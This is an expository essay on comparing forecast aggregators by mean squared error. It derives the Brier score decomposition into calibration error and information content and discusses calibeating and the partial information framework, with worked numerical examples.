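# Mean squared error for comparing forecast aggregators: calibration and information content

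## Forecasts, combined forecasts and squared error

Someone who needs a forecast can often get several. A weather service runs more than one model, a bank asks more than one economist, and a forecasting tournament collects hundreds of probabilities for the same election. Forecast aggregation turns such a set into one number. The familiar method is to average. Other methods take the median, give more weight to forecasters with good records, or push the average closer to 0 or 1. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, note that the choice of method can largely determine how good the final forecast is. They also describe the field's history as mostly empirical, with researchers trying out methods on events whose results they already had and keeping whichever performed best. Comparing methods this way requires a measure of performance,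 and a standard one is squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

### Outcomes, averages and the base rate

The outcome, Y, is the quantity that the forecasters are trying to predict. For an event, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast, X, is a number that someone states before learning Y. An aggregator is a rule that combines several forecasts into one, called the aggregate. Given forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the averaging rule returns 0.75 and the median rule returns 0.7.

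The expectation of Y, written E[Y], is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, E[Y] = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. For an event, the expectation is how often it happens, which forecasters call the base rate. The variance, Var(Y) = E[(Y − E[Y])²], is the average squared distance between the outcome and its expectation. In this town, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. For any event with base rate b, it is b(1 − b), which peaks at 0.25 when b is one half.

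Now suppose a barometer falls on a quarter of all mornings, and rain follows on 60% of those days but on only 20% of the others. The conditional expectation E[Y|barometer] is the average outcome given the reading, so it is 0.6 on days when the barometer falls and 0.2 on the rest. Its average over all days is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3, which is the base rate.

All of this also applies to forecasts of a quantity rather than an event. In the lecture notes *Estimation*, Parekh and Rao (2021) ask the reader to guess the weight of the next person to telephone. With no other information, the sensible guess is the population average, which is 51 kg in their data. If the caller mentions being 1.42 m tall, 44 kg is a much more sensible guess.

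### Squared error and the Brier score

The squared error of a forecast is (Y − X)². A forecaster who says 0.7 pays 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. One such payment says little about the forecaster, so the comparison has to rest on an average, and there are two averages to keep apart. The expected squared error, E[(Y − X)²], averages over the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, meaning every combination of the two weighted by its probability. Nobody observes it directly. The mean squared error averages over the questions that forecasters have actually answered and that have since resolved:

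(1/n) × [(Y₁ − X₁)² + … + (Yₙ − Xₙ)²]

The subscripts number the questions. If the questions are independent draws from the same distribution, the second average converges to the first as n grows, by the law of large numbers. With only a few dozen questions, the two averages can still differ enough that the worse forecaster ranks first.

The mean squared error of probability forecasts of events is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, a short tutorial for practising forecasters, Kolassa points out that the score is mean squared error with the outcome coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

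Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that under the scoring schemes of the time a forecaster could often do better by studying the scheme than by studying the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to do it. The original version adds the squared error on "rain" to the squared error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the version now in general use. The figures below use the modern 0-to-1 version. In Brier's example, it rains on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts score 0.095. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by saying 0.3 every time. This scores 0.21, which is the variance of the outcome because the forecast equals the average. Saying 0.2 every time, perhaps because the long-run climate records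 suggest it, scores 0.22. Forecasting no rain with certainty every time, because that is the likelier result on any one occasion, scores 0.30.

The Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour precipitation forecasts, and some people objected at first. Brier attributed part of the objection to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, among the score's current users.

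A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions it covers. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, and forecasts it every day, scores 0.0475 where it rains on 5% of days and 0.25 where it rains on half of them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasts cover exactly the same situations. Otherwise the comparison mixes the forecasters' skill with the difficulty of what they had to predict.

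### Why it pays to state what one believes

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and announces x. With probability p the penalty will be (1 − x)², and otherwise it will be x². The expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p

= p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The first term does not depend on the announcement. The second is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who wants a low expected penalty should announce p. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give the example of a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6. The expected penalty is 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. The difference is only 0.05², as the formula requires, so squared error penalizes small misstatements very lightly.

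Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Absolute error is not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65, and would minimize the expected error by reporting 1.

The same two lines of algebra can be interpreted in a second way. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, separates honesty from accuracy with a pair of exercises. In the honesty exercise, p is the forecaster's belief, and the conclusion is that the forecaster cannot expect to gain by lying. In the accuracy exercise, p is the frequency with which the event occurs over a long run of independent repetitions. Two forecasters, Alice and Babur, both report their beliefs sincerely, but only Alice's belief equals p. Babur, who believes x, will have a long-run average score that is worse than Alice's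 by (x − p)².

### The best forecast from given information

The argument extends from a single belief to any body of information. Let m = E[Y|information], and let g be any other forecast that someone could compute from the same information. Writing Y − g as (Y − m) + (m − g) and squaring gives

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + 2E[(Y − m)(m − g)] + E[(m − g)²].

The middle term is zero. Once the information is fixed, m − g is a fixed number, and Y − m averages to zero because m is the average of Y in exactly those circumstances. What remains is

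E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²],

so no forecast from that information has a lower expected squared error than m. Parekh and Rao draw this as Pythagoras' theorem, with the two terms on the right as the squared sides of a right triangle. When the information is empty, m is simply E[Y], which is why the base rate is the best forecast for someone who knows nothing else. In the rainy town, ignoring the barometer costs 0.21 a day on average. Using it costs 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.18. (The result is not peculiar to squares: *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) extends it to a wider family of penalties.)

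Satopää and colleagues build their account of aggregation on this fact. They assume that each forecaster i reports E[Y|information of i], so forecasters disagree because they have different information. By "information" they mean what a forecaster actually uses. Someone who predicts elections from the economy alone has only economic information in this sense, even if they have read many polls. Their model is an idealisation, because real forecasters also misjudge what they know, and some of the variation in their forecasts is unrelated to the outcome.

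The person combining the forecasts has the reported forecasts as information, so the best aggregate is E[Y|X₁, …, Xₙ], where the subscripts now number the forecasters. It has the lowest expected squared error of all functions of those forecasts. Satopää and colleagues call it the revealed aggregator and distinguish it from an "oracular" aggregator, which would have all the information the forecasters used. The two can differ because a forecast may not convey all the information behind it. For example, one forecaster may say 0.5 because they have no evidence, and another because two strong pieces of evidence cancel, but the person combining the forecasts cannot distinguish these cases from the number alone.

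Computing the best aggregate requires the joint distribution of all the forecasts and the outcome, which people hardly ever have. They use averages, medians and other methods instead, which is why there are different aggregators to compare.

### Scoring against what happened

Some readers will feel that it is unfair to score a forecast against the outcome. If the chance of rain really was 70%, a forecast of 0.7 was exactly right, yet its squared error is 0.49 if the day stays dry. These readers may prefer to compare the forecast with the true probability.

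Nobody can look up an event's probability. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter contrasts a temperature forecast, which anyone can check with a thermometer, with a forecast of the chance of rain. There is no "probability-ometer" to check the second forecast, and we can observe only whether it rains.

It is also doubtful whether the quantity exists. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) examines whether any of the main interpretations of probability gives a single case its own risk. The most promising approach gives essentially unique values, but only relative to a specified body of information, and typically no one can compute them. For example, on a morning when the barometer falls, the correct probability of rain is 0.6 for someone who has read it and 0.3 for someone who has not. Neither person has made a mistake, and it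 is hard to see what would make either number *the* probability of rain.

Not everyone accepts this. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, assume that each event has an actual but unknown probability and want to measure how far forecasts fall from it. The disagreement doesn't affect a ranking by expected squared error. Suppose the actual probability is 0.7 and two forecasters say 0.6 and 0.9. Measured against 0.7, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. Measured against the outcome, their expected squared errors are 0.22 and 0.25. Both are higher by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the gap between the forecasters is 0.03 either way. Lai and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of events grows, the difference between two forecasters' average scores converges to the difference they would have if scored against the actual probabilities.

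A score against outcomes does not, by itself, measure how good a forecaster is. A score of 0.22 could come from a nearly perfect forecaster of an unpredictable event or a poor forecaster of an easy one. This limitation does not matter when choosing between aggregators on the same questions.

### Two forecasters with one signal each

A small example shows why the choice of aggregator is not obvious. Two signals, s₁ and s₂, are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the event has probability 0.5 + 0.2s₁ + 0.2s₂. For instance, s₁ could be an economic indicator and s₂ a poll. Forecaster 1 sees only s₁ and Forecaster 2 sees only s₂.

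When s₁ is +1, the event has probability 0.9 or 0.5, depending on a signal that Forecaster 1 cannot see. The two cases are equally likely, so Forecaster 1's best forecast is the average of the two probabilities, 0.7. When s₁ is −1, the same reasoning gives 0.3. Forecaster 2 uses s₂ in the same way. Each of the four signal combinations in the rows below occurs a quarter of the time.

| s₁ | s₂ | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Probability given both signals |
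|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Someone who has seen neither signal forecasts the base rate of 0.5 and has an expected squared error of Var(Y) = 0.25. Each forecaster alone has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In this example, a forecast of 0.7 or 0.3 reveals the forecaster's signal, so the last column is also the best aggregate.

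In the first row both forecasters say 0.7, so their average is also 0.7, as it would be if the second forecast added nothing to the first. But the two forecasts rest on independent signals that point the same way, and anyone who knew how the example works would say 0.9. Someone who saw only the two forecasts could not be sure of that, because 0.7 would be correct if both forecasters had seen the same signal. Even when the first row comes up, the event fails to happen one time in ten, and 0.9 then does worse than 0.7, with a squared error of 0.81 instead of 0.49.

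We can compare any two ways of combining these forecasts by their expected squared error over all four rows, and call the one with the lower error better. But this single total doesn't show separately how well an aggregate sorts likely events from unlikely ones and whether its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An aggregator can improve on one of these while getting worse on the other.

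## Splitting the error into calibration and information content

Suppose a forecaster in the rainy town reads the barometer every morning and overreacts to it. They forecast a 0.9 chance of rain when it falls and 0.1 when it does not, although it rains on 60% of the days when it falls and on 20% of the others. Their expected squared error is 0.21, the same as that of a colleague who never looks at the barometer and forecasts 0.3 every day.

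Someone who noticed the overreaction could replace 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.1 with 0.2, which would reduce the error to 0.18. Nobody can improve the colleague's forecasts this way, because they are the same every day. The two original errors are equal but have different causes, which a little algebra can separate.

### The recalibrated version of a forecast

Let X be any forecast, from a person or an aggregator, and let M = E[Y|X] be its recalibrated version, the average outcome among cases with the same forecast. For the overreacting forecaster, M is 0.6 when X is 0.9, and 0.2 when X is 0.1.

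A forecast is calibrated if M = X for every value the forecaster states. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that this happens exactly when X is the best forecast from some body of information, however small. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated number and the recalibrated one, E[(X − M)²]. Here the gap is 0.3 on a quarter of days and 0.1 on the rest, so the calibration error is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03.

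The information content is Var(M), the average squared distance between the recalibrated forecast and the base rate. The average of M is the base rate because the group averages, weighted by group size, average to the overall average. M is 0.3 above the base rate on a quarter of days and 0.1 below it on the rest, so the information content is also 0.03. The two figures match because this forecaster doubles every departure from the base rate.

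The definition uses M and not X because forecasts can vary without carrying information. A forecaster who says 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss gives forecasts that vary widely. But it rains on 30% of days whichever way the coin lands, so M is always 0.3 and the information content is zero.

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) gives a further reason to think of Var(M) as information. If you can work out forecast B from forecast A, then A has at least as much information content as B. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves a similar result with a more general notion of being better informed.

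### Deriving the split

The algebra that made the conditional expectation the best forecast also works when the only information is the forecast X itself. Write the error as the sum of two gaps, Y − X = (Y − M) + (M − X), and square it. The cross term, 2E[(Y − M)(M − X)], vanishes as before, because M − X is fixed once X is known and Y − M then averages to zero. On the days when the overreacting forecaster says 0.9, for instance, M − X is always −0.3, while Y − M is 0.4 on the 60% of days with rain and −0.6 on the other 40%. What remains is

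E[(Y − X)²] = E[(Y − M)²] + E[(X − M)²].

The last term is the calibration error. The other, E[(Y − M)²], is the variance of the outcome among cases with the same forecast, averaged over the forecasts. To bring in the information content, split the total variance of the outcome in the same way, using Y − E[Y] = (Y − M) + (M − E[Y]). The cross term vanishes again, since M − E[Y] is also a fixed number once X is known, and so

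Var(Y) = E[(Y − M)²] + Var(M).

Statisticians know this as the law of total variance. Solving it for E[(Y − M)²] and substituting gives the full decomposition:

E[(Y − X)²] = Var(Y) − Var(E[Y|X]) + E[(X − E[Y|X])²].

The expected squared error is the variance of the outcome, minus the information content, plus the calibration error. For the overreacting forecaster this is 0.21 − 0.03 + 0.03, and for the colleague who always says 0.3 it is 0.21 − 0 + 0.

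The variance of the outcome does not depend on the forecasts, so if two aggregators answer the same questions, it cancels when we subtract one mean squared error from the other. The difference comes entirely from their information content and their calibration error. An aggregator with more information content can have a larger calibration error and still have a lower mean squared error, provided the extra calibration error is smaller than the extra information content.

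Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* reaches the same result by comparing the scores of the forecast as issued, its recalibrated version, and the base rate. For the overreacting forecaster, these are 0.21, 0.18 and 0.21. The calibration error is how much recalibration lowers the score (0.21 − 0.18), and the information content is how far the recalibrated forecast scores below the base rate (also 0.21 − 0.18). This is probably the easiest way to remember the two quantities, since both are differences between scores that someone could obtain.

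### Murphy's version and the competing names

The decomposition comes from weather forecasting. Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into two parts in 1963. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, published the three-part form in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*.

Murphy worked with a finite record of forecasts. Suppose there are N of them, and they take K different values. A forecaster states the value Pₖ on nₖ occasions, and the event happens on oₖ of these. Let ō be the frequency of the event in the whole record. Then the Brier score is equal to

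Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ/nₖ − Pₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ/nₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

where both sums run over the K values. Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. They are the calibration error, the information content and the variance of the outcome, with observed frequencies in place of probabilities. For example, take a record of 20 days. The forecaster says 0.9 on five of them, three of which are rainy, and 0.1 on the other fifteen, three of which are also rainy. The terms are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.21, as before.

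This identity holds exactly for any record, but its terms may be poor estimates of the long-run quantities, particularly when few forecasts repeat.

The two-part form splits the error into the calibration error and the average variance within groups of identical forecasts, usually called refinement. Lower refinement is better, although the word suggests the opposite. Refinement equals the variance of the outcome minus the information content, so on a fixed set of questions, ranking forecasts from lowest to highest refinement gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest information content. Across different sets of questions, refinement also depends on how variable the outcomes were, and Murphy's version removes that dependence.

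The same quantities have different names in different fields:

| Quantity | Formula | Meteorology | Econometrics | Economic theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | E[(X − M)²] | reliability | miscalibration | calibration score |
| Information content | Var(M) | resolution | resolution | – |
| Variance of the outcome | Var(Y) | uncertainty | uncertainty, or entropy | – |
| Average variance within groups | E[(Y − M)²] | refinement | expected conditional entropy | refinement score |

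Some of these names can mislead. A perfectly reliable forecast has a "reliability" of 0. Sanders used "sharpness" for the average variance within groups, but statisticians now mostly use it for how concentrated a forecaster's stated probability distribution is, which can be computed without the outcomes. "Resolution" also has a second meaning. Satopää and Ungar describe it as the distance between the forecasts and the base rate. The two meanings agree for calibrated forecasts, because X and M are the same, but not for uncalibrated ones. The coin-tossing forecaster would have a great deal of resolution in Satopää and Ungar's sense.

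### Forecasts of quantities

The derivation requires only that Y have finite variance, so it applies to forecasts of inflation or temperature as well as to forecasts of events coded 0 or 1. If inflation averages 3% whenever an economist forecasts 2%, then the recalibrated forecast M is 3% when the original forecast X is 2%.

In Pohle's artificial example, the outcome is Y = μ + ε, where μ and ε are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so Y has variance 2. A well-informed forecaster can know μ in advance, but nobody can know ε. The noisy forecasters below see only the sum of μ and an unrelated error, here with variance 0.5.

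| Forecaster | Forecast | Information content | Calibration error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Informed | μ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign-reversed | −μ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Noisy | μ + error | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | ⅔ × (μ + error) | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 |

The noisy forecaster uses the unadjusted reading as their forecast. The added error makes the reading less informative, and it also makes large readings too large on average, which is a calibration error. Shrinking every forecast by a third removes the calibration error but can't recover the lost information. If the added error has a variance above 1, the noisy forecaster does worse than the uninformed one, even though their forecasts still contain information. Pohle suggests that forecasters often face a trade-off between information and calibration. A model with more variables may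 capture more of what matters, but it also creates more opportunities for systematic mistakes.

Pohle also applied the decomposition to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey's average forecasts of inflation and GDP growth are far less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration at either horizon and attributed the drop in accuracy to a loss of information content. If that is right, forecasters would need more information to improve their next-quarter forecasts, because adjusting the stated numbers would not help.

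### Calibrated and ignorant, or informed and wrong

The uninformed forecaster in Pohle's example is perfectly calibrated. So is the colleague who says 0.3 every day, because it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster can therefore have zero calibration error and know nothing about any particular day.

Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker example in *Calibeating*. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days, both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The difference is entirely due to information content. A third forecaster notices the pattern but is more cautious, saying 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This forecaster is uncalibrated, with a calibration error of 0.0625, but their Brier score is also 0.0625,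 well below the 0.25 of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

A forecaster can also know a great deal and still score very badly. In the example with two signals, someone who has seen both knows that the probability of the event is 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the signals. If they report these probabilities, their expected squared error is 0.17. Now suppose the form they fill in has the event coded the wrong way round, so they submit one minus the probability each time. The event then happens 90% of the time when they submit 0.1 and 10% of the time when they submit 0.9.

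M still takes the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so the information content is (0.4² + 0 + 0 + 0.4²)/4 = 0.08, as it was before the mistake. The calibration error is (0.8² + 0 + 0 + 0.8²)/4 = 0.32. The expected squared error is 0.25 − 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.49, nearly twice what they would get by saying 0.5 every time. Yet anyone who discovered the mistake would prefer these forecasts to those of either forecaster with a single signal, whose expected squared error is 0.21.

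Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two separate jobs, sorting cases into groups that share a forecast and labelling each group with a number. Information content depends only on the sorting. If we change the forecast values but keep different values different, the groups and their average outcomes stay the same, and only the calibration error changes. Even a forecaster who labelled groups of days "red" and "blue" could have plenty of information content, although we could not compute a squared error until someone gave each colour a number.

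Merging groups, however, can reduce the information content. Suppose the person with both signals can answer only "likely" or "unlikely", and counts 0.5 as likely. Three of the four signal combinations are then labeled "likely", and the event happens in 63% of those cases. The information content falls from 0.08 to about 0.053, and no choice of numbers for the two labels can restore the lost information.

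Zhu and Ebert conclude that statistical correction of weather forecasts can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. The same applies to aggregators. A formula that pushes averages away from the base rate can change only the calibration error, as long as it never maps two different averages to the same number. Switching from the average to the median can also change the information content, because the two rules may group the cases differently.

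### Whether calibration has value in itself

If it rains on 70% of the days when a forecaster says 0.7, the forecaster seems to have got something right, whatever their squared error. Philosophers and statisticians argued in the 1980s about how much this agreement with frequencies matters. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, used it to justify the rules of personal probability, arguing that degrees of belief that break the rules could not match the frequencies, however events turned out.

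Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, who follows the rules of probability and updates on outcomes as they come in, expects to be well calibrated in the long run. He thought this had destructive implications for the theory of coherence, because real forecasters can be badly calibrated, but a coherent forecaster cannot suspect that they are.

Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), used the result to argue against calibration. Two coherent forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's weather while each is practically certain of being calibrated in the long run, so long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one opinion to the other. In the short run, Seidenfeld argued, a calibration score is harmful because it rewards forecasters for ignoring some of their evidence and quoting the more predictable frequency in a larger class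 of cases.

A forecaster rewarded for calibration can do better by hiding what they know. Suppose they face ten independent days and know that the chance of rain is 0.9 on five of them and 0.1 on the other five. If they report these probabilities, the observed frequency in each group of five will usually differ from the stated probability by chance, and the expected calibration error over the ten days is 0.9 × 0.1/5 = 0.018. If they say 0.5 every day instead, all ten days form one group, whose observed frequency varies less by chance, and the expected calibration error falls to 0.009.

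A subjectivist can resist a poor calibration record in a different way, by blaming luck. *The calibration question* proposes that they could reasonably do this for particular bad experiences, but must weigh it against the possibility that their own knowledge was inadequate. Luck is a perfectly good explanation for a record of ten days, but it gets harder to believe as the record grows.

I think Seidenfeld's objection to calibration as a score is right, but it doesn't apply to squared error, because calibration error is only one part of squared error. Over those ten days, the honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.09, while the one who says 0.5 every day expects 0.25.

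Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. The forecaster has to randomize, because otherwise an adversary could predict each forecast and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below one half. But the method requires no knowledge of meteorology, so *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure.

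Calibration does make forecasts more convenient to use. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider someone who makes a series of decisions and takes every forecast at face value. They show that the calibration error, measured in the losses that matter to this person, is exactly the extra loss from doing so, compared with taking the action that would have been best on average over all the times the same forecast came up. Users can avoid this extra loss by correcting the forecasts, but only if they have a long record of the forecaster's past performance.

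### Removing calibration error without losing information

The Foster–Vohra method achieves calibration by ignoring whatever the forecaster knows. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration and keep the information. This is easy in hindsight but hard in advance, because the correction depends on how often it rained after each stated forecast, which nobody knows until the days are over. If it rained on 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, one can change each of those forecasts to 40%, and likewise for every other stated value. The groups of days stay the same, the calibration error disappears, and the Brier score falls by exactly the amount of that error.

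Foster and Hart solve this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days when the forecaster stated the same number. If the overreacting forecaster has said 0.9 on 25 days and it rained on 16 of them, the next 0.9 becomes 0.64. They call this "calibeating" because, in the long run, its Brier score is lower than the forecaster's by at least the forecaster's calibration error. The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an adversary chooses both, as long as the number of different forecasts stays limited.

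The proof rests on an identity for the variance. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the outcomes in one group, and let x̄ᵢ be the average of the first i of them. Then

Σ (xᵢ − x̄ₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ₋₁)²,

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. The left side is the total squared error from using the final average, which is available only in hindsight. The procedure uses the running average, and its total squared error is Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ₋₁)². By the identity, the running average costs an extra (1/i)(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ₋₁)² on the i-th occasion. For events this is at most 1/i, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is at most ln n + 1. The extra cost therefore grows only logarithmically while the number of days grows linearly. With k different forecasts over t days, the Brier score of the replaced forecasts exceeds the original refinement by at most k(ln t + 1)/t.

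This bound can still be large for a forecasting tournament. If the forecaster uses the eleven values 0, 0.1, …, 1, the bound is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. The theorem guarantees no improvement until the bound falls below the calibration error, which takes more than 3,300 days for an error of 0.03, like that of the overreacting forecaster. With only two values, it takes about 480 days. These are worst-case figures, and the excess will be lower for most real sequences. But Foster and Hart also show that no procedure can guarantee an excess that shrinks faster than (ln t)/t.

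The replaced forecasts may themselves be uncalibrated. A second, randomized procedure in the same paper fixes this, and is calibrated while still beating the original forecaster by the required amount. (For scores other than squared error, beating a forecaster in this way is harder to guarantee.)

Foster and Hart extend the result to several forecasters at once, which brings it close to aggregation. The simplest way is to group days by the combination of forecasts and use the past frequency of rain for each combination. If the days are independent draws from one distribution, these frequencies converge to E[Y|X₁, …, Xₙ], the best aggregate. But two forecasters who each use eleven values produce 121 combinations, and five produce 161,051, most of which would never come up twice.

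## The error of a calibrated aggregate and its variance

Suppose a forecaster has no calibration error, or someone has already corrected it. The stated forecast X then equals its recalibrated version M, so the information content Var(M) is just Var(X), and the three-part split shrinks to

E[(Y − X)²] = Var(Y) − Var(X).

Of two calibrated aggregates for the same questions, the one with the higher variance has the lower expected squared error, by exactly the difference between their variances.

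In the example with two signals, each forecaster says 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Every forecast is 0.2 away from the base rate of 0.5, so the variance is 0.04 and the error is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The best aggregate has a variance of 0.08, so its error is 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17.

### A direct proof

Satopää and Ungar prove the identity without the three-part split. Multiplying out the square gives

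E[(Y − X)²] = E[Y²] − 2E[XY] + E[X²].

When a calibrated forecast X is 0.7, the outcome Y averages 0.7, so the product XY averages 0.7². The same holds for every other forecast value, so E[XY] = E[X²], and the mean squared error E[(Y − X)²] simplifies to E[Y²] − E[X²]. X and Y also have the same mean, so subtracting its square from both terms shows that the error equals Var(Y) − Var(X).

When a calibrated forecaster gives an event probability x, it happens with probability x, so the expected squared error is x(1 − x). The overall error is therefore the average of X(1 − X), which anyone can compute from the forecasts alone.

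One could therefore rank calibrated aggregators by the variance of their forecasts before any question resolves. If two aggregators answer the same thousand questions with variances of 0.05 and 0.08, the more variable one should have a mean squared error about 0.03 lower. But nobody can check calibration without outcomes, and forecasts can also vary because of noise, which doesn't improve them.

Variance is often considered undesirable elsewhere in statistics. When someone weighs the same stone ten times, any spread in the readings is error because the stone's weight is fixed. A forecaster faces a different outcome on each question, and calibrated forecasts can vary only by tracking those outcomes. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, draw this contrast with models that treat higher variance as more noise.

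### The right triangle

The identity is Pythagoras' theorem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) treats random variables as vectors with one coordinate for each possible state of the world. The squared distance between two variables is the average of their squared difference, and they are at right angles when their product averages zero.

The corners of the triangle are the base rate E[Y], the forecast X and the outcome Y. The squared distance from the base rate to the outcome is Var(Y), from the base rate to the forecast it is Var(X), and from the forecast to the outcome it is the expected squared error. The right angle is at the forecast because, for each stated value, X − E[Y] is fixed and Y − X averages zero, so their product also averages zero. In the two-signal example, the hypotenuse is 0.5. The short sides are 0.2 and 0.458 for Forecaster 1, and 0.283 and 0.412 for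 the best aggregate.

These triangles share a hypotenuse, so by Thales' theorem their right-angled corners all lie on the sphere with that hypotenuse as its diameter. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing is at the base-rate end of the diameter, and one who knows the outcome is at the other end. The further a calibrated forecast is from the base rate, the closer it is to the outcome.

The theorem also applies to two forecasts when one uses all the information in the other. In the two-signal example, Forecaster 1, the best aggregate and the outcome form a second right triangle, with the right angle at the best aggregate. Forecaster 1 is always 0.2 away from the best aggregate, whose mean squared error is 0.17, so Forecaster 1's mean squared error is 0.17 + 0.2² = 0.21. The average squared distance between the two forecasts is the increase in error from not knowing the other signal.

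### The partial information framework

So far, calibration has been a property of a forecast's record. The partial information framework connects it to what forecasters know. Satopää and colleagues introduced the framework for probabilities, and Satopää, Jensen and colleagues extended it to quantities. It describes the outcome and all the forecasters' information with one joint distribution. As before, each forecaster reports the average outcome given the part of that information they use, and these parts can overlap in any way.

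In one of the datasets, 416 undergraduates guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. All the students saw the same photographs, so within the framework their guesses can differ only because they used what they saw differently.

The assumption that everyone makes the best use of their information is equivalent to calibration, though it may seem strong. The proof is short in both directions.

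Suppose first that X = E[Y|information]. Different information can lead to the same X, but the average outcome is X in each case, so the average over all these cases is also X. Hence E[Y|X] = X, and the forecast is calibrated. Now suppose that X is calibrated. Then X = E[Y|X], so X is the best forecast from at least one information set, the one containing only X.

This set may be much smaller than what the forecaster knows. That is not a problem for aggregation, because the person combining the forecasts never sees what a forecast leaves out.

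The single joint distribution is a more serious assumption. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues call it substantive and argue that any probability model of aggregation needs something like it. They also point out that one can interpret it as the long-run joint frequencies of forecasts and outcomes. This interpretation is enough for comparing aggregators by expected squared error and doesn't require the forecasters to share a prior opinion.

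*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) cites studies that found well-calibrated groups among meteorologists, bookmakers, economic forecasters and experienced tournament bridge players. A proper score also rewards calibration, so Satopää and colleagues consider the assumption of calibration partly self-fulfilling for sophisticated forecasters. The framework applies to other forecasters only after someone has corrected their forecasts.

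### More information means more variance

Suppose Forecaster 2 knows everything that Forecaster 1 knows, and perhaps more. Averaging Forecaster 2's forecasts over whatever Forecaster 1 cannot see gives Forecaster 1's forecast, so X₁ is a calibrated forecast of X₂. The variance identity then applies with X₂ in place of the outcome:

E[(X₂ − X₁)²] = Var(X₂) − Var(X₁).

The left side cannot be negative, so the better-informed forecast is at least as variable as the other. The variance ranges from 0, for a forecaster who can only state the base rate, to Var(Y), for one who always knows the outcome.

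The reverse inference fails, because a more variable forecast need not contain the information in a less variable one. The variance of a calibrated forecast measures how much a forecaster knows, in units of squared error, but does not identify what they know. Suppose the event has probability 0.5 + 0.3s₁ + 0.1s₂. Forecaster 1, who knows only s₁, has variance 0.09, and Forecaster 2, who knows only s₂, has variance 0.01. Forecaster 1 will score much better but still doesn't know s₂, and someone who knew both signals would have variance 0.10.

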